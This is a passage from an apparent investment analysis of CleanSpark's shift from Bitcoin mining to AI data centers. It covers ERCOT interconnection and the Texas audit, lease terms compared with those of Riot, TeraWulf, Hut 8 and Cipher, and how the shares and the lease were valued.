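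### How a large user gets power in Texas

Most of Texas has its own grid. ERCOT runs it, local utilities own the lines, and the Public Utility Commission (PUC) regulates both. A developer that wants power for a large data center goes through five steps:

1. The developer secures land and asks the local utility for a connection.
2. The utility studies whether its lines can carry the extra load and what it would have to build.
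3. The two sign an interconnection agreement. The developer provides financial security, such as a letter of credit, pays its share of the construction costs and tells the utility to start building.
4. ERCOT checks whether the wider grid can serve the load, and from what date.
5. ERCOT includes the load in a quarterly stability assessment, which tests how the grid copes as new power plants and large users come online. It can then approve the site to draw power.

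Texas Senate Bill 6 (SB 6), the 2025 law on large power users, makes it harder to hold a place in the queue without a serious project. Users of 75 MW or more must disclose duplicate requests, pay at least $100,000 for the first study, prove that they control the land and make a financial commitment. The study fee is trivial compared with the cost of a data center, but the security and construction payments can be hard for a small developer to afford.

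SB 6 also requires large users that connect after 2025 to let the utility cut their power when a grid emergency forces it to black out customers. An AI tenant at Sealy or Brazoria would therefore need batteries and generators to keep running through such a cut.

ERCOT used to review large projects one at a time. It began moving to batches after receiving 225 new requests in a single year, according to Energy Central's *As data centers jostle to get on Texas' grid*. Under the old method, a study of one project could go out of date as soon as another developer applied nearby. In a batch study, ERCOT tests projects together and can approve part of a request. A developer that wants 500 MW by 2028 might get 100 MW at first and the rest after the utility has upgraded its lines.

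In the first round, called Batch Zero, ERCOT sorts the projects into three groups, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's client note *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026). "Base load" projects have already had enough study. "Studied load" projects need a new study, with results due on 9 April 2027. All other projects have to wait for a later round.

ERCOT's board approved the rules on 2 June 2026, according to LLI Radar's *PGRR145 / NPRR1325 · the batch study process*. Developers that wanted base load status had to submit their documents by 10 July.

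### The tenant's exclusivity over both sites

Four days after that deadline, CleanSpark announced the Sandersville lease and said the same tenant had exclusivity over all 885 MW in Texas. On the August call, transcribed by S&P Global Market Intelligence, Schultz said the exclusivity agreement referred back to many of the terms in the Sandersville lease and that the tenant wanted to "rinse and repeat".

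If 70% of the Texas power had reached the tenant's computers, as at Sandersville, the two sites would have supported about 620 MW of critical IT load. Leasing them at the same average rent would have brought in almost $1.2 billion a year.

But the tenant had not promised to rent anything. Schultz described the position as "an exclusivity window, not at the finish line". CleanSpark had agreed to this exclusivity while, he said, rents were rising and terms were improving for landlords.

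Mike Colonnese, an analyst at H.C. Wainwright, asked whether the tenant was waiting for final ERCOT approval before signing. Schultz did not answer directly, but said that if this tenant dropped out, another company would soon replace it because so many wanted power and the sites were well advanced.

### Austin County's moratorium

On 27 July, less than two weeks after CleanSpark announced the exclusivity, Austin County adopted a countywide moratorium on AI data centers. Henry Hearle of B. Riley Securities asked on the August call whether the moratorium could affect Sealy.

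Sudock replied that the moratorium was temporary and that courts had overturned many similar local attempts to write zoning rules. He said county leaders had more questions that would be answered and that the project would go ahead "in short order", but he did not say that Sealy was exempt.

His legal argument is plausible, because Texas counties have only the powers the legislature gives them and generally cannot zone land. But a lawsuit takes time, and winning one would not make the data center welcome. A county can also refuse tax breaks. A tenant would notice the contrast with Sandersville, where local leaders supported the project.

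Schultz suspected that much of the opposition in Texas was to new 765-kilovolt transmission lines across farmland, which he said CleanSpark's sites do not need. He admitted he was speculating, and his theory doesn't explain why a county would stop the data centers themselves. Water, noise and traffic are more likely reasons, and the state soon began asking developers about all three.

Sudock said on the same call that data centers had cut their water use to nearly zero. That is true of some designs, such as closed cooling loops that reuse the same water, but evaporative systems can consume a lot. The tenant's engineering requirements will largely determine the cooling at Sealy, so CleanSpark can't give the county a full answer on water use until it has a tenant.

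### The governor's audit

On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the PUC and ERCOT to audit all data centers seeking a connection before approving any more. Any project that failed to comply "must be denied connection to the Texas grid", he wrote in his letter (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026).

Abbott wanted to keep the grid reliable, and complained that some data centers had not complied with a state survey of their water and power use. Gibson Dunn reported that ERCOT was considering requests for about 474 GW, nine-tenths of it for data centers. Demand on the grid peaked at about 85.5 GW in August 2023, less than a fifth of the amount requested. Most of the projects will never be built, but ERCOT has to work out which ones will be before it can plan for them.

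The governor was also worried about household bills. In June he told the PUC to make data centers pay the full cost of electric infrastructure (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans*, 2026). In July he promised that residents "will not foot the bill for this industry's growth" (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers*, 2026).

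Within hours, ERCOT paused the study and, according to its *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026), dropped its 7 August date for classifying projects. It also stopped approving data centers and crypto mines of 75 MW or more to draw power. Seventeen such projects, with a combined peak demand of 6,608 MW over five years, had completed every other step, according to ERCOT's 20 August slides for the PUC (2026). None would get approval before the November elections, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*.

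CleanSpark bought the land for AI, but while the pause on mines lasts, it can't use a large mine to hold its power in Texas until a data center is ready.

The audit has two parts. In the first, ERCOT checks whether projects meet the Batch Zero rules. Depending on how a project qualified, the developer may have to prove that it controls the site, has contracts with builders, has ordered equipment with long delivery times and has provided financial security. Developers can explain inconsistencies, but a project loses its place in Batch Zero if it fails the check or its developer does not respond.

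The second part is a review of each project's effect on its community. ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). The governor wanted to know about each project's water supply, cooling, noise, lights, traffic, distance from neighbors, tax breaks and ownership.

The state may struggle to act on these answers. On 19 August, regulators told a Texas House committee that they had no explicit authority over community impact and would rely on developers' voluntary statements, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The first part of the audit is therefore the more immediate threat to a project.

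ERCOT's list of possible proofs includes confirmation of the end-use customer. If the developer will not use the power itself, ERCOT suggests a binding contract with the customer as evidence. When CleanSpark applied, it had an exclusive partner but no binding contract, and now it has no exclusive partner either. If either site's status depends on this proof, then without a lease CleanSpark could lose its place in Batch Zero as well as the rent.

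The moratorium could raise a similar question about Sealy. Some developers have to state that they hold the necessary local approvals or need none. The deadline for base load documents was 10 July, 17 days before Austin County acted, so a statement that was accurate then might need revisiting now.

### Where each block of power stands

In its results release of 11 May, CleanSpark (2026) called 585 MW of its Texas power "ERCOT-approved". That was correct under the old process, but Sudock said in August that Sealy and the first phase at Brazoria still needed a final decision under the new process, Batch Zero, before they could connect.

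In early September, CleanSpark (2026) reported that ERCOT had conditionally classified the same 585 MW as base load and had put the other 300 MW, the second phase at Brazoria, in the studied load group. The table combines these decisions with the timetable management gave in February.

| Block | MW | Earlier ERCOT approval | Conditional status, September 2026 | Power expected, as of February 2026 |
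|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealy, first part | About 207 | 2025 | Base load | First half of 2027 |
| Sealy, remainder | About 78 | 2025 | Base load | Later than the first part |
| Brazoria, first phase | 300 | 2026 | Base load | Q4 2027 to Q1 2028 |
| Brazoria, second phase | 300 | None | Studied load | After the first phase |

Schultz called the result "as expected". A month earlier he had told analysts that almost 900 MW in Texas would almost certainly get base load status. Sudock had been more careful on the same call, saying that ERCOT had not yet decided about the last 300 MW. About a third of the power Schultz had counted ended up in the weaker group.

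Sudock was optimistic about that last block because CleanSpark had examined the local transmission lines before buying the land and found plenty of capacity. The April batch study could still show too little capacity, because it tests whether the lines have room for the project along with everything else ERCOT expects in the area. ERCOT could also approve only part of the 300 MW at first.

The 585 MW is safer but not final. ERCOT plans to file its audit report on 10 December, a week before the PUC meets. ERCOT had already planned to check developers' documents after classifying their projects, as Gibson Dunn noted, so base load projects would have faced this check even without the governor's order.

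### Does the audit favor CleanSpark?

Schultz argued in August that it did. He compared Texas with the Las Vegas housing market 20 years earlier, saying that hyperscalers kept meeting people who had put down a deposit on land near a power line and applied to ERCOT. SB 6 required these applicants to put up money, which many could not do. CleanSpark had the money and hoped to buy their better sites.

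ERCOT's figures give this argument some support. In July it received 41 requests for exceptions to the Batch Zero rules. Nine were about the deadline for financial security, and one developer asked to be excused from the security entirely. But 21 came from developers that lacked the required interconnection study. More of these developers were behind on engineering than on money, so a buyer would need time as well as cash to use their sites.

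Developers also struggled with the technical models that ERCOT needs to predict how a data center will behave on the grid. By 20 August, ERCOT had reviewed 290 of these models and found only about 18% initially acceptable. An experienced company should do better, though CleanSpark's experience is mostly with Bitcoin mines.

The audit also delayed developers that had money and had done the work, most clearly those behind the 17 projects that needed only ERCOT's permission to start. A developer with a finished building and debt to service loses more from several idle months than a speculator who has paid only a deposit. CleanSpark avoided the worst of the delay because its Texas sites were not ready.

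CleanSpark's finances are also less of an advantage at this scale. At the construction cost per megawatt estimated for Sandersville, data centers using all 885 MW would cost $6.2 billion to $7.4 billion. If lenders covered 90%, CleanSpark would have to provide $620 million to $740 million. That is most of the value of its September holdings of cash and bitcoin, which were worth roughly $810 million in early December, and it may need some of that money for Sandersville. Building only at Sealy would be more manageable, requiring about $200 million to $240 million from CleanSpark with the same share of debt.

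In August, Schultz said that talks had "not skipped a beat" and that CleanSpark still expected power on the original dates. But by late November the exclusivity had expired because of changes in the regulatory environment, according to CFi.CN's account of the annual results. CleanSpark was still talking to several possible customers, including the Sandersville tenant.

The tenant may still be interested. ERCOT's final decision was pending, and a company has little reason to commit to a 20-year lease just before learning whether the site will get power. CleanSpark can now negotiate with other companies again, and Schultz had predicted that a new search would produce better terms. But he had also said CleanSpark was well placed to pass the audit, and the audit's first visible effect on the company was that a leading customer let its reservation lapse.

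Schultz was probably right that the audit raised the value of CleanSpark's other sites, but the company could lose more in Texas than it would gain elsewhere. On the August call, Greg Lewis of BTIG put CleanSpark's remaining power in Wyoming, Georgia and Tennessee at 340 MW, well under half of the 885 MW in Texas. The possible expansion at Washington, Georgia, would change that comparison but is still at an early stage.

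Management's case is weakest where it assumes that the state objects mainly to speculators. Audits can remove speculators, but a well-funded data center may still use scarce water, disturb its neighbors or raise household bills. Austin County's moratorium covers AI data centers in general, regardless of their developers' funding.

New laws could make Texas less attractive even to developers that pass the audit. The legislature meets in January 2027, and Holland & Knight reported that a senior member of the House committee said he expected to pass a bill repealing the sales tax exemption for data centers. The state sales tax is 6.25%, so without the exemption a tenant would pay $62.5 million more for each $1 billion of equipment it buys. That would give the tenant less reason to accept a high rent.

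The November election added to the uncertainty. Tiarsmith (2026) reports in *Texas Blue Wave Could Threaten 27% Of Planned U.S. Data Center Power* that shares in AI cloud companies fell the next morning, and that those with the largest Texas operations fell most. Data centers in Texas face pressure from both parties, since Abbott, who ordered the audit, is a Republican.

### When a data center could open

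CleanSpark now expects power at its Texas sites in stages from mid-2027 to 2028, according to CFi.CN, and says construction of the electrical equipment is on schedule. That is close to the February timetable, though "mid-2027" could mean the first part of Sealy gets power after June.

ERCOT's quarterly stability assessments will help determine when Sealy and Brazoria can start drawing power. Projects in the August 2026 assessment can start in the first quarter of 2027, and those in the November assessment can start in the second quarter. ERCOT expected to include six large users in August and up to 17 in November, but it did not name them. If Sealy missed both assessments, its earliest start under the same pattern would be the third quarter of 2027. Brazoria's first phase would need to be in the May 2027 assessment to start that December.

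For now, the lack of a tenant is likely to delay rent more than the power supply will. If CleanSpark signed a lease for Sealy in January 2027 and built as fast as it plans to at Sandersville, the first hall would open between March and July 2028. By then the site could have had power for about a year.

CleanSpark could mine Bitcoin at Sealy in the meantime if ERCOT allowed it. But at the hashprice and power cost used earlier for December 2026, a 207 MW mine would lose about $12 million a year before paying for staff and repairs.

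## How the lease compares with those of other Bitcoin miners

CleanSpark signed its first AI lease two years after Core Scientific did, and its managers say it benefited from waiting. On the February 2026 call transcribed by S&P Global Market Intelligence, Schultz said AI infrastructure offered "meaningful second-mover advantages" because rents had risen and leases now divided risk more evenly. When CleanSpark announced the Sandersville lease in July, he said it validated this thesis. In August he ranked the lease among the best in the sector after adjusting for risk.

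Schultz's case rests mainly on four terms. CleanSpark leases directly to a large technology company, while some earlier miners leased to a smaller cloud company backed by a larger one. The lease needs no third-party guarantee, so CleanSpark gave no guarantor a stake in the business. It runs for 20 years, longer than most. Schultz also said in February that he was negotiating late-delivery penalties that would not threaten the company's existence, and implied that the penalties in some earlier leases did.

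### Two years of leases

Core Scientific was the first of these miners to sign, in June 2024, with 12-year contracts to host 200 MW of CoreWeave's computers. The two companies later expanded the deal to about 590 MW. In August 2025 TeraWulf leased more than 360 MW in New York State to Fluidstack, a neocloud, with a guarantee from Google. Cipher signed directly with Amazon's cloud division that November. In January 2026 Riot Platforms, which has two large sites in Texas, signed a small lease with the chip designer AMD. Hut 8 leased 352 MW in May, and CleanSpark signed its lease in July.

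Riot has since signed two larger leases, both with the same AI lab. The first, signed in August, covers its Rockdale site. Bloomberg identified the tenant as Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, according to The Block's *Riot Platforms stock jumps 25% after-hours on $9.1 billion AI deal* (2026). Moadel's *Riot Platforms Soars 20% on Earnings and $28 Billion Corsicana AI Lease* (2026) reports that the second, signed in November for Corsicana, is the biggest in Riot's history.

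### Why a 20-year average flatters the rent

The table shows each lease's total rent divided by its length and critical IT load. Riot Platforms (2026) published the Rockdale terms, and the Corsicana terms come from 品傳媒's *Riot與前沿AI實驗室簽910MW、15年租約 長期合約營收達380億美元* (2026). The last column shows the estimated rent for the first year, assuming every lease has a 3% escalator.

| Landlord | Signed | Critical IT load | Term | Total rent | Average per kW per month | First year per kW per month |
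|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific | June 2024 | 200 MW | 12 years | $3.5 billion | $122 | $103 |
| TeraWulf | August 2025 | 360 MW | 10 years | $6.7 billion | $155 | $135 |
| Hut 8 | May 2026 | 352 MW | 15 years | $9.8 billion | $155 | $125 |
| CleanSpark | July 2026 | 175 MW | 20 years | $6.6 billion | $157 | $117 |
| Riot, Rockdale | August 2026 | 191 MW | 20 years | $9.1 billion | $199 | $148 |
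| Riot, Corsicana | November 2026 | 910 MW | 15 years | $28 billion | $171 | $138 |

On average, CleanSpark's rent is slightly higher than TeraWulf's and Hut 8's, but in the first year it is 14% below TeraWulf's and 6% below Hut 8's.

The ranking changes because the average for a longer lease includes more of the later, higher rents. Suppose two landlords both charge $100 per kW in the first year and raise the rent by 3% a year. The one with a 10-year lease reports an average of $115, and the one with a 20-year lease reports $134, although their tenants pay the same rent in each of the first ten years. Over its first ten years, Sandersville's rent will average about $134, compared with TeraWulf's $155.

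The assumption that rents rise 3% a year fits Riot's leases well. Two five-year extensions would raise the Rockdale total from $9.1 billion to $16.1 billion, which implies that rent rises almost exactly 3% a year, if it keeps rising at the same rate during the extensions. The same method gives about 2.7% for Corsicana. For Core Scientific, TeraWulf and Hut 8, the 3% rate is only an assumption. If their rents rise more slowly, their first-year rents are higher than the table shows, and CleanSpark's compares less favorably with them.

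Cipher's lease with Amazon, agreed eight months before CleanSpark's, is the closest match because both landlords deal directly with a very large technology company. Cipher's lease is worth $5.5 billion over 15 years for 300 MW. The 300 MW appears to be gross capacity, since it equals the site's whole power supply, so a fair comparison uses CleanSpark's gross figure of nearly 250 MW. Cipher's first-year rent, again with a 3% escalator, is then about $82 per gross kW per month, roughly the same as CleanSpark's.

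### Who pays the running costs

Schultz warned analysts in August that headline comparisons can mislead because leases differ in length, structure and risk (transcript by S&P Global Market Intelligence). CleanSpark's lease compares less favorably after adjusting for length, but more favorably after adjusting for running costs, because the lease is triple-net and the tenant pays them all.

Riot's chief executive, Jason Les, said on the August results call that the company expects to keep 80% to 90% of the rent at Rockdale as NOI and to spend $11 million to $12 million per critical megawatt on construction (Riot Platforms, 2026). TeraWulf expected to keep about 85% and to spend $8 million to $10 million. The table applies these estimates to the first-year rents.

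| | TeraWulf | CleanSpark | Riot, Rockdale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Fluidstack, a neocloud | Global technology company | AI lab |
| Running costs | Landlord pays some | Tenant pays | Landlord pays some |
| Guarantee | Google | None | Not final in August 2026 |
| Construction cost per critical MW | $8–10 million | $10–12 million | $11–12 million |
| First delivery planned | 2026 | Q4 2027 | December 2027 |
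| First-year NOI per kW per month | $115 | $117 | $118–133 |
| First-year yield on construction cost | 13.8–17.2% | 11.7–14.0% | 11.8–14.5% |

After running costs, CleanSpark and TeraWulf earn almost the same amount. Hut 8 would keep its full $125 in rent under a triple-net lease, but only about $100 if it spent a fifth of the rent on running costs.

CleanSpark's income is more certain than TeraWulf's and Riot's because rising running costs could reduce their income but not CleanSpark's. Over 20 years, this is a real advantage that first-year figures don't show.

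But construction became more expensive while CleanSpark waited. In February, Vecchiarelli estimated a cost of $9 million to $11 million per critical megawatt, and by July the estimate had risen to $10 million to $12 million. TeraWulf's estimate from August 2025 was lower than both, so it expected a better first-year yield than CleanSpark does from nearly the same income. Some of the increase may pay for the heavier cooling that newer chips need. Schultz called CleanSpark's range normal for the current generation of data centers.

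Schultz's statement that rents had risen is true if measured from 2024. Core Scientific's first-year rent was about $103 per kW per month, although CoreWeave also agreed to fund the conversion of the buildings and recover the money through credits against its fees. Rents have not risen steadily since August 2025. The tenant's credit seems to explain more of the differences than the date of the lease. Amazon pays about the same as CleanSpark's highly rated tenant, while Fluidstack and the AI lab leasing from Riot pay more. Six or seven leases are too few to be sure, but landlords normally expect a higher rent from a tenant that is more likely to fail.

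### The direct contract and the missing guarantee

CleanSpark's claim is strongest when its lease is compared with TeraWulf's. Google agreed to cover up to $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations and in return received warrants (rights to buy shares) for about 14% of TeraWulf. To give a guarantor the same stake, CleanSpark would have to issue about 41 million new shares.

A direct contract doesn't always remove the need for a guarantee. Riot signed directly with its AI lab at Rockdale, but in August it was still arranging what it called an "investment-grade credit backstop". Until the backstop was in place, Riot relied on a $573 million temporary loan from Morgan Stanley to order equipment and start work. Riot got a first-year rent 26% higher than CleanSpark's in return for accepting a tenant that needed more credit support.

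CleanSpark accepted lower rent in exchange for a safer lease, which is reasonable for a company building its first data center with borrowed money. A safer lease usually lets a company borrow at a lower interest rate, but so far CleanSpark pays a higher rate on its notes than most comparable borrowers.

CleanSpark did not have to be late to get a strong tenant. Cipher signed with Amazon, which needed no guarantor, in November 2025. Three months later, Schultz was still looking for a similar lease, which he said would "set the standard for the quality of the agreement".

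### Is a longer lease better?

CleanSpark's 20-year lease term is longer than those of Core Scientific, TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8, and equal to Riot's at Rockdale. Its main benefit is that the rent continues long after CleanSpark's debt falls due in 2031. TeraWulf's 10-year lease will have only about half its term left by then, so a lender would have to give more weight to whether the tenant renews.

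The drawback of the long lease is that CleanSpark can't charge more if market rents rise faster than the escalator. Schultz believes rents are still rising, in which case a shorter lease at Sandersville would let CleanSpark raise the rent sooner. The long lease is valuable mainly as protection in case he is wrong and other developers build enough data centers to bring rents down.

### Penalties and actual delays

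Schultz's evidence for harsh penalties in early leases is indirect. He said in February that other miners had blacked out much of their leases in public filings because the delay terms were so punitive. But companies often black out prices, designs and other commercial terms, so the redactions don't show how severe the penalties were.

CleanSpark has not published the size of its own penalties either, so the claim that they are milder remains unproven.

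Miners that moved into AI data centers early have had construction problems. Core Scientific's project for CoreWeave at Denton, Texas, fell behind schedule in 2025. That November, CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast for the year and blamed delays at an outside developer's data center. Schultz said in February that some competitors in West Texas had a couple of thousand workers on one site and were struggling to provide housing, food and bathrooms. He expected CleanSpark to avoid this problem through factory assembly.

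Riot's first project went better. Riot delivered 25 MW to AMD by May 2026 and says the work was on time and within budget. A second 25 MW was under construction in August, with the last part due in May 2027. CleanSpark has studied other companies' mistakes, but it has not yet delivered a data hall, so the expected benefit is unproven.

### What the early movers gained

The clearest gain from signing earlier would have been earlier rent. If CleanSpark had signed when TeraWulf did and built at the pace it now plans, Sandersville would open 11 months sooner. Rent for those months would total about $225 million at the first-year rate, or roughly $60 million after interest. The mine would recover about $42 million of this at the profit margins of spring 2026, but none of it at December's Bitcoin price.

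Riot also benefited from starting small. Its AMD lease covers only 50 MW, and the average rent of $106 per kW per month is the lowest of any lease discussed here. But Riot expected to spend $170 million on it, or $3.4 million per critical megawatt, probably because it could reuse existing buildings. Average NOI of $51 million a year gives a 30% yield on that cost, about twice Sandersville's.

Riot's finance chief, Jason Chung, told analysts in August that the company was close to borrowing against the first AMD building. He expected the loan to be nearly double what Riot had put in, and planned to spend the money at Rockdale. AMD also has options on another 150 MW there. CleanSpark has over 100 MW around Atlanta's airport that might suit a tenant of AMD's size, but it spent its first year in the AI business pursuing larger tenants.

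In the third quarter of 2026, Riot still collected only about $7.7 million in base rent, compared with $116 million in mining revenue.

Riot also sold bitcoin before the price collapsed. In the first nine months of 2026 it sold 20,264 coins for about $1.5 billion, or about $74,000 each, mostly to build data centers. Those coins would have been worth $900 million on 4 December. CleanSpark kept most of its coins, which lost value as the price fell. Riot could not have known that the price would fall so far, but paying for the data centers gave it a reason to sell.

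### Riot's later lease at Corsicana

Riot's Corsicana lease is better than CleanSpark's in several ways, which is consistent with the idea that signing later improves the terms. Both leases are triple-net, and Riot's has an expected NOI margin of about 99%. Its first-year rent of $138 per kW per month is 18% higher than CleanSpark's. Riot must pay only $2 million per critical megawatt toward construction. The tenant is due to reimburse the other $4 million in stages, using project loans that give lenders no claim on Riot's other assets. If those loans are unavailable, the tenant will pay from its own funds and recover the money through rent credits.

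Riot expects a 33% yield on total cost, based on the average rent. The first-year yield would be about 27%, still roughly twice CleanSpark's. But Riot is leasing powered land, so its tenant has to provide more of the data center than CleanSpark's tenant does. This makes Riot's rent more impressive, but it also makes the two companies' construction costs harder to compare.

The 910 MW figure is higher than Riot's August estimate that Corsicana's 1 GW supply could support 756 MW of critical IT load. The tenant may have a more efficient design, or the new lease may count capacity differently. Per kW of grid connection, the first-year rent is about $125 a month at Corsicana and $82 at Sandersville, an even wider gap.

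The Corsicana lease supports Schultz's belief that rents and terms were still improving in 2026, at least for landlords willing to accept an AI lab as a tenant. It also suggests that CleanSpark did not sign at the best time, since a company that signed four months later got a higher rent and a tenant that pays for most of the construction.

Riot signed its lease later than CleanSpark but plans to deliver the first 400 MW in September 2027, before CleanSpark's first hall is due to open, and the rest by July 2028.

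That August, both companies had non-binding letters of intent in Texas. Riot's was with one tenant for all of Corsicana, and CleanSpark's was for its 885 MW at Sealy and Brazoria. Riot signed its lease within three months, while CleanSpark's exclusivity agreement expired. The most likely reason is that Riot, according to Les, already had full approval for its power, while CleanSpark was waiting for ERCOT. A developer that already has power can take its time negotiating, but CleanSpark bought its Texas land only after several other miners had signed their first AI leases.

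## How investors valued the change

CleanSpark's shares traded at about $22 on the day it announced its AI strategy in October 2025, when it had no tenant and had just hired someone to run the new business. Nine months later, just before it signed its first lease, a 20-year agreement with a highly rated technology company, the shares traded at $12.36.

| Date | Event | CleanSpark share | Bitcoin |
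|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2025 | AI strategy announced | About $22 | About $111,000 |
| 10 November 2025 | Terms of the convertible notes set | $15.03 | About $106,000 |
| 13 November 2025 | Note sale completed | $11.98 | About $100,000 |
| 13 July 2026 | Day before the lease | $12.36 | About $65,000 |
| 14 July 2026 | Lease announced | $13.45 | About $65,000 |
| About 22 August 2026 | After the Texas audit order | $12.77 | About $71,000 (quarter's average) |
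| 24 November 2026 | Annual results | About $5.50 | About $60,000 |

*CleanSpark signs $6.6 billion, 20-year data center lease* (The Block, 2026) gives the price on 13 July. The next day's close is calculated from *Cleanspark’s (CLSK) “Buy” Rating Reiterated at Chardan Capital* (Jones, 2026), which reports that a broker's $19 target was 41.26% above the share price. The August price is from *CleanSpark, Inc. (CLSK) Stock Analysis* (InTickers).

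The November price is a rough estimate. CleanSpark's shares began 2026 at a little over $10 and had fallen 45.4% by late November, while the S&P 500 index of large US companies rose 5.7%, according to 中财网's *CleanSpark业绩大幅超出预期 Zacks却维持卖出评级* (2026). That article appeared before US trading opened on 25 November, so the figure does not include investors' response to the annual results.

### How the shares moved on each announcement

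CleanSpark's shares rose by as much as 13% on the day it announced the new strategy, Pan reported. Three weeks later they had lost almost a third of their value, though Bitcoin was down only about 5%. They fell another 20% in the three days after the company set the terms of its convertible notes.

On 25 November 2025, CleanSpark reported a loss of 1 cent a share, when analysts had forecast a profit of 26 cents, and revenue 4% below their forecast. Yet the shares gained 12.3% the next day, according to AllInvestView's *CleanSpark, Inc. Q4 2025 Earnings Recap* (2025). Investors may have cared more about Schultz's prediction that the company would have a lease in much less than a year. Thirty days after the results, CleanSpark still had no lease and the shares were 22.5% lower.

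CleanSpark's shares traded at $14.45, up 17%, before the market opened on the day of the lease announcement. They rose by as much as 22% during the day but closed 9% higher. Riot's shares did better on its own leases, rising 25% in after-hours trading on the Rockdale deal in August and 20% on the Corsicana deal, announced with its results in November.

By about 22 August, after Governor Abbott's audit order and CleanSpark's quarterly results, the company's shares had fallen 5% from their close on the day of the lease but were still slightly above their price before the lease. They then lost more than half their value by late November. Bitcoin rose to about $83,600 at the end of September before falling back to around $60,000, which can explain only part of the loss. In the same months, CleanSpark borrowed at a higher rate than most of its rivals, and its exclusivity agreement in Texas lapsed.

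### Why the shares were cheaper before the lease than in October

CleanSpark owned about 13,900 bitcoin at the end of June 2026. Between 20 October and mid-July, the price of bitcoin fell by about $45,000, so the holding lost about $630 million, or $2.40 for each of the company's 257 million shares. The share price fell by $9.64 over the same period, so the loss on its bitcoin accounts for about a quarter of the fall.

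The accounts support this estimate. The value of CleanSpark's coins, including those held by lenders as collateral, fell from $1.48 billion at the end of September 2025 to $815 million at the end of June 2026, according to the company's August results (CleanSpark, 2026). That loss of $2.60 a share is slightly larger than the estimate because Bitcoin was cheaper in late June than in mid-July.

Mining profit also fell. In April to June 2025, the latest quarter CleanSpark had reported when it announced its strategy, the mines earned $108.5 million after power and other direct costs. A year later they earned $52.5 million, a drop of $224 million at an annual rate. If investors value the mines at four years of profit, which is generous for machines that wear out so quickly, that drop takes off another $3.50 a share.

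That leaves about $3.70. Some of it probably reflects higher overheads, since quarterly payroll rose from $16.4 million to $27.8 million before the AI business had collected any rent. The share buyback also lost 32 cents for each remaining share, because CleanSpark paid $15.03 a share, or $82 million more in total than the same shares would have cost on 13 July.

Debt made all these losses worse for shareholders. Lenders are owed the same amount even when the business is worth less, so shareholders bear the whole loss. CleanSpark's debt minus its cash doubled from $0.78 billion in September 2025 to $1.58 billion in June 2026.

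But the timing doesn't fit this explanation well, because most of the damage from Bitcoin and mining came after the shares had fallen. The shares dropped from $22 to $11.98 in the first 24 days, when Bitcoin lost only about 10%. From then until just before the lease, they gained 3% while Bitcoin lost about 35%.

The fall is better explained by an October price that was too high. Shares of miners with AI contracts had risen sharply, and buyers seem to have valued CleanSpark as if it would soon have a contract too. When that enthusiasm faded, CleanSpark's shares fell in less than a month by as much as Bitcoin's later decline might have caused anyway.

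Between mid-November and mid-July, cheaper Bitcoin and lower mining profit should have lowered the share price by about $4, again counting four years of profit, but the price held. The approaching lease probably made up the difference. Schultz had been telling investors about a front-runner for Sandersville since February.

*Bitcoin Is Down 44% and Its Miners Are Up 90%* (Guberti, 2026) reports that a fund of miners' shares (ticker WGMI) had gained 90% by mid-August 2026 while Bitcoin was down 44%, so investors were not avoiding the whole industry. Those figures are hard to compare with CleanSpark's 42% fall between October and August because they probably cover a year, including the rally of autumn 2025. Still, other miners had signed leases while CleanSpark was looking for a tenant, and their share prices appear to have risen as a result.

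### Enterprise value per megawatt

A quick way to compare miners is by how much investors are paying per megawatt of power, which is enterprise value divided by megawatts. Enterprise value is the market value of a company's shares plus its debt minus its cash, or roughly what it would cost to buy the whole company. For a miner, it makes sense to subtract its bitcoin too, because the buyer could sell it.

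The table uses the company's accounts for September 30, 2025 and June 30, 2026, the closest dates available. The contracted power figures are from September 2025 and August 2026.

| | 20 October 2025 | 13 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares outstanding | 284 million | 257 million | 257 million |
| Market value of the shares | $6.25 billion | $3.17 billion | $3.45 billion |
| Plus debt | $0.82 billion | $1.78 billion | $1.78 billion |
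| Minus cash | $0.04 billion | $0.20 billion | $0.20 billion |
| Minus bitcoin | $1.48 billion | $0.81 billion | $0.81 billion |
| Enterprise value | $5.55 billion | $3.94 billion | $4.22 billion |
| Contracted power | 1,027 MW | 1,800 MW | 1,800 MW |
| Enterprise value per MW | $5.4 million | $2.2 million | $2.3 million |

By this measure, investors paid more than twice as much for a megawatt in October, when CleanSpark had no AI tenant, as they did on the day it announced one. That is consistent with October's price being inflated. But much of the power CleanSpark added between those dates was in Texas and not yet usable, and a megawatt due in 2027 or 2028 should cost less than one available now.

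The value per megawatt can depend more on which megawatts are counted than on the news. If Texas is worth nothing, the company had about 1,215 MW on 13 July and investors were paying $3.2 million for each. Adding the second phase at Brazoria to the contracted power gives about 2,100 MW, at $1.9 million each. A company can make itself look cheap by announcing more power. Schultz told analysts in August that CleanSpark was studying another 6.5 to 7 GW of projects and that many rivals would have counted such projects in their pipelines (transcript by S&P Global Market Intelligence).

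The method also values a megawatt leased for 20 years the same as one that powers a loss-making mine. It can show that a company is priced differently from its rivals, but explaining why requires valuing each site separately.

### What the Sandersville lease was worth

In a sum-of-the-parts valuation, an analyst values each business separately, adds up the results and subtracts the debt. Vecchiarelli invited that approach in February, when he said in a CleanSpark release that the company was building "multiple, independently valuable earnings streams".

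The lease is the easiest part to value because property investors have a standard method. They divide a building's yearly net operating income (NOI) by the yield buyers accept on similar buildings. At a 7% yield, a building with $7 million in NOI is worth $100 million. The landlord's gain is that value minus the cost of construction.

Sandersville would be worth $3.51 billion at an illustrative yield of 7%, based on estimated net operating income (NOI) of $246 million in its first full year. Subtracting $2.1 billion, management's high estimate of the building cost, would leave a gain of $1.41 billion, or $5.51 a share. The next table shows the results for other yields and for management's 20-year average NOI of $330 million.

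| Yield buyers accept | Gain, using first-year NOI | Per share | Gain, using average NOI | Per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $2.00 billion | $7.79 | $3.40 billion | $13.24 |
| 7% | $1.41 billion | $5.51 | $2.61 billion | $10.18 |
| 8% | $0.98 billion | $3.80 | $2.03 billion | $7.89 |

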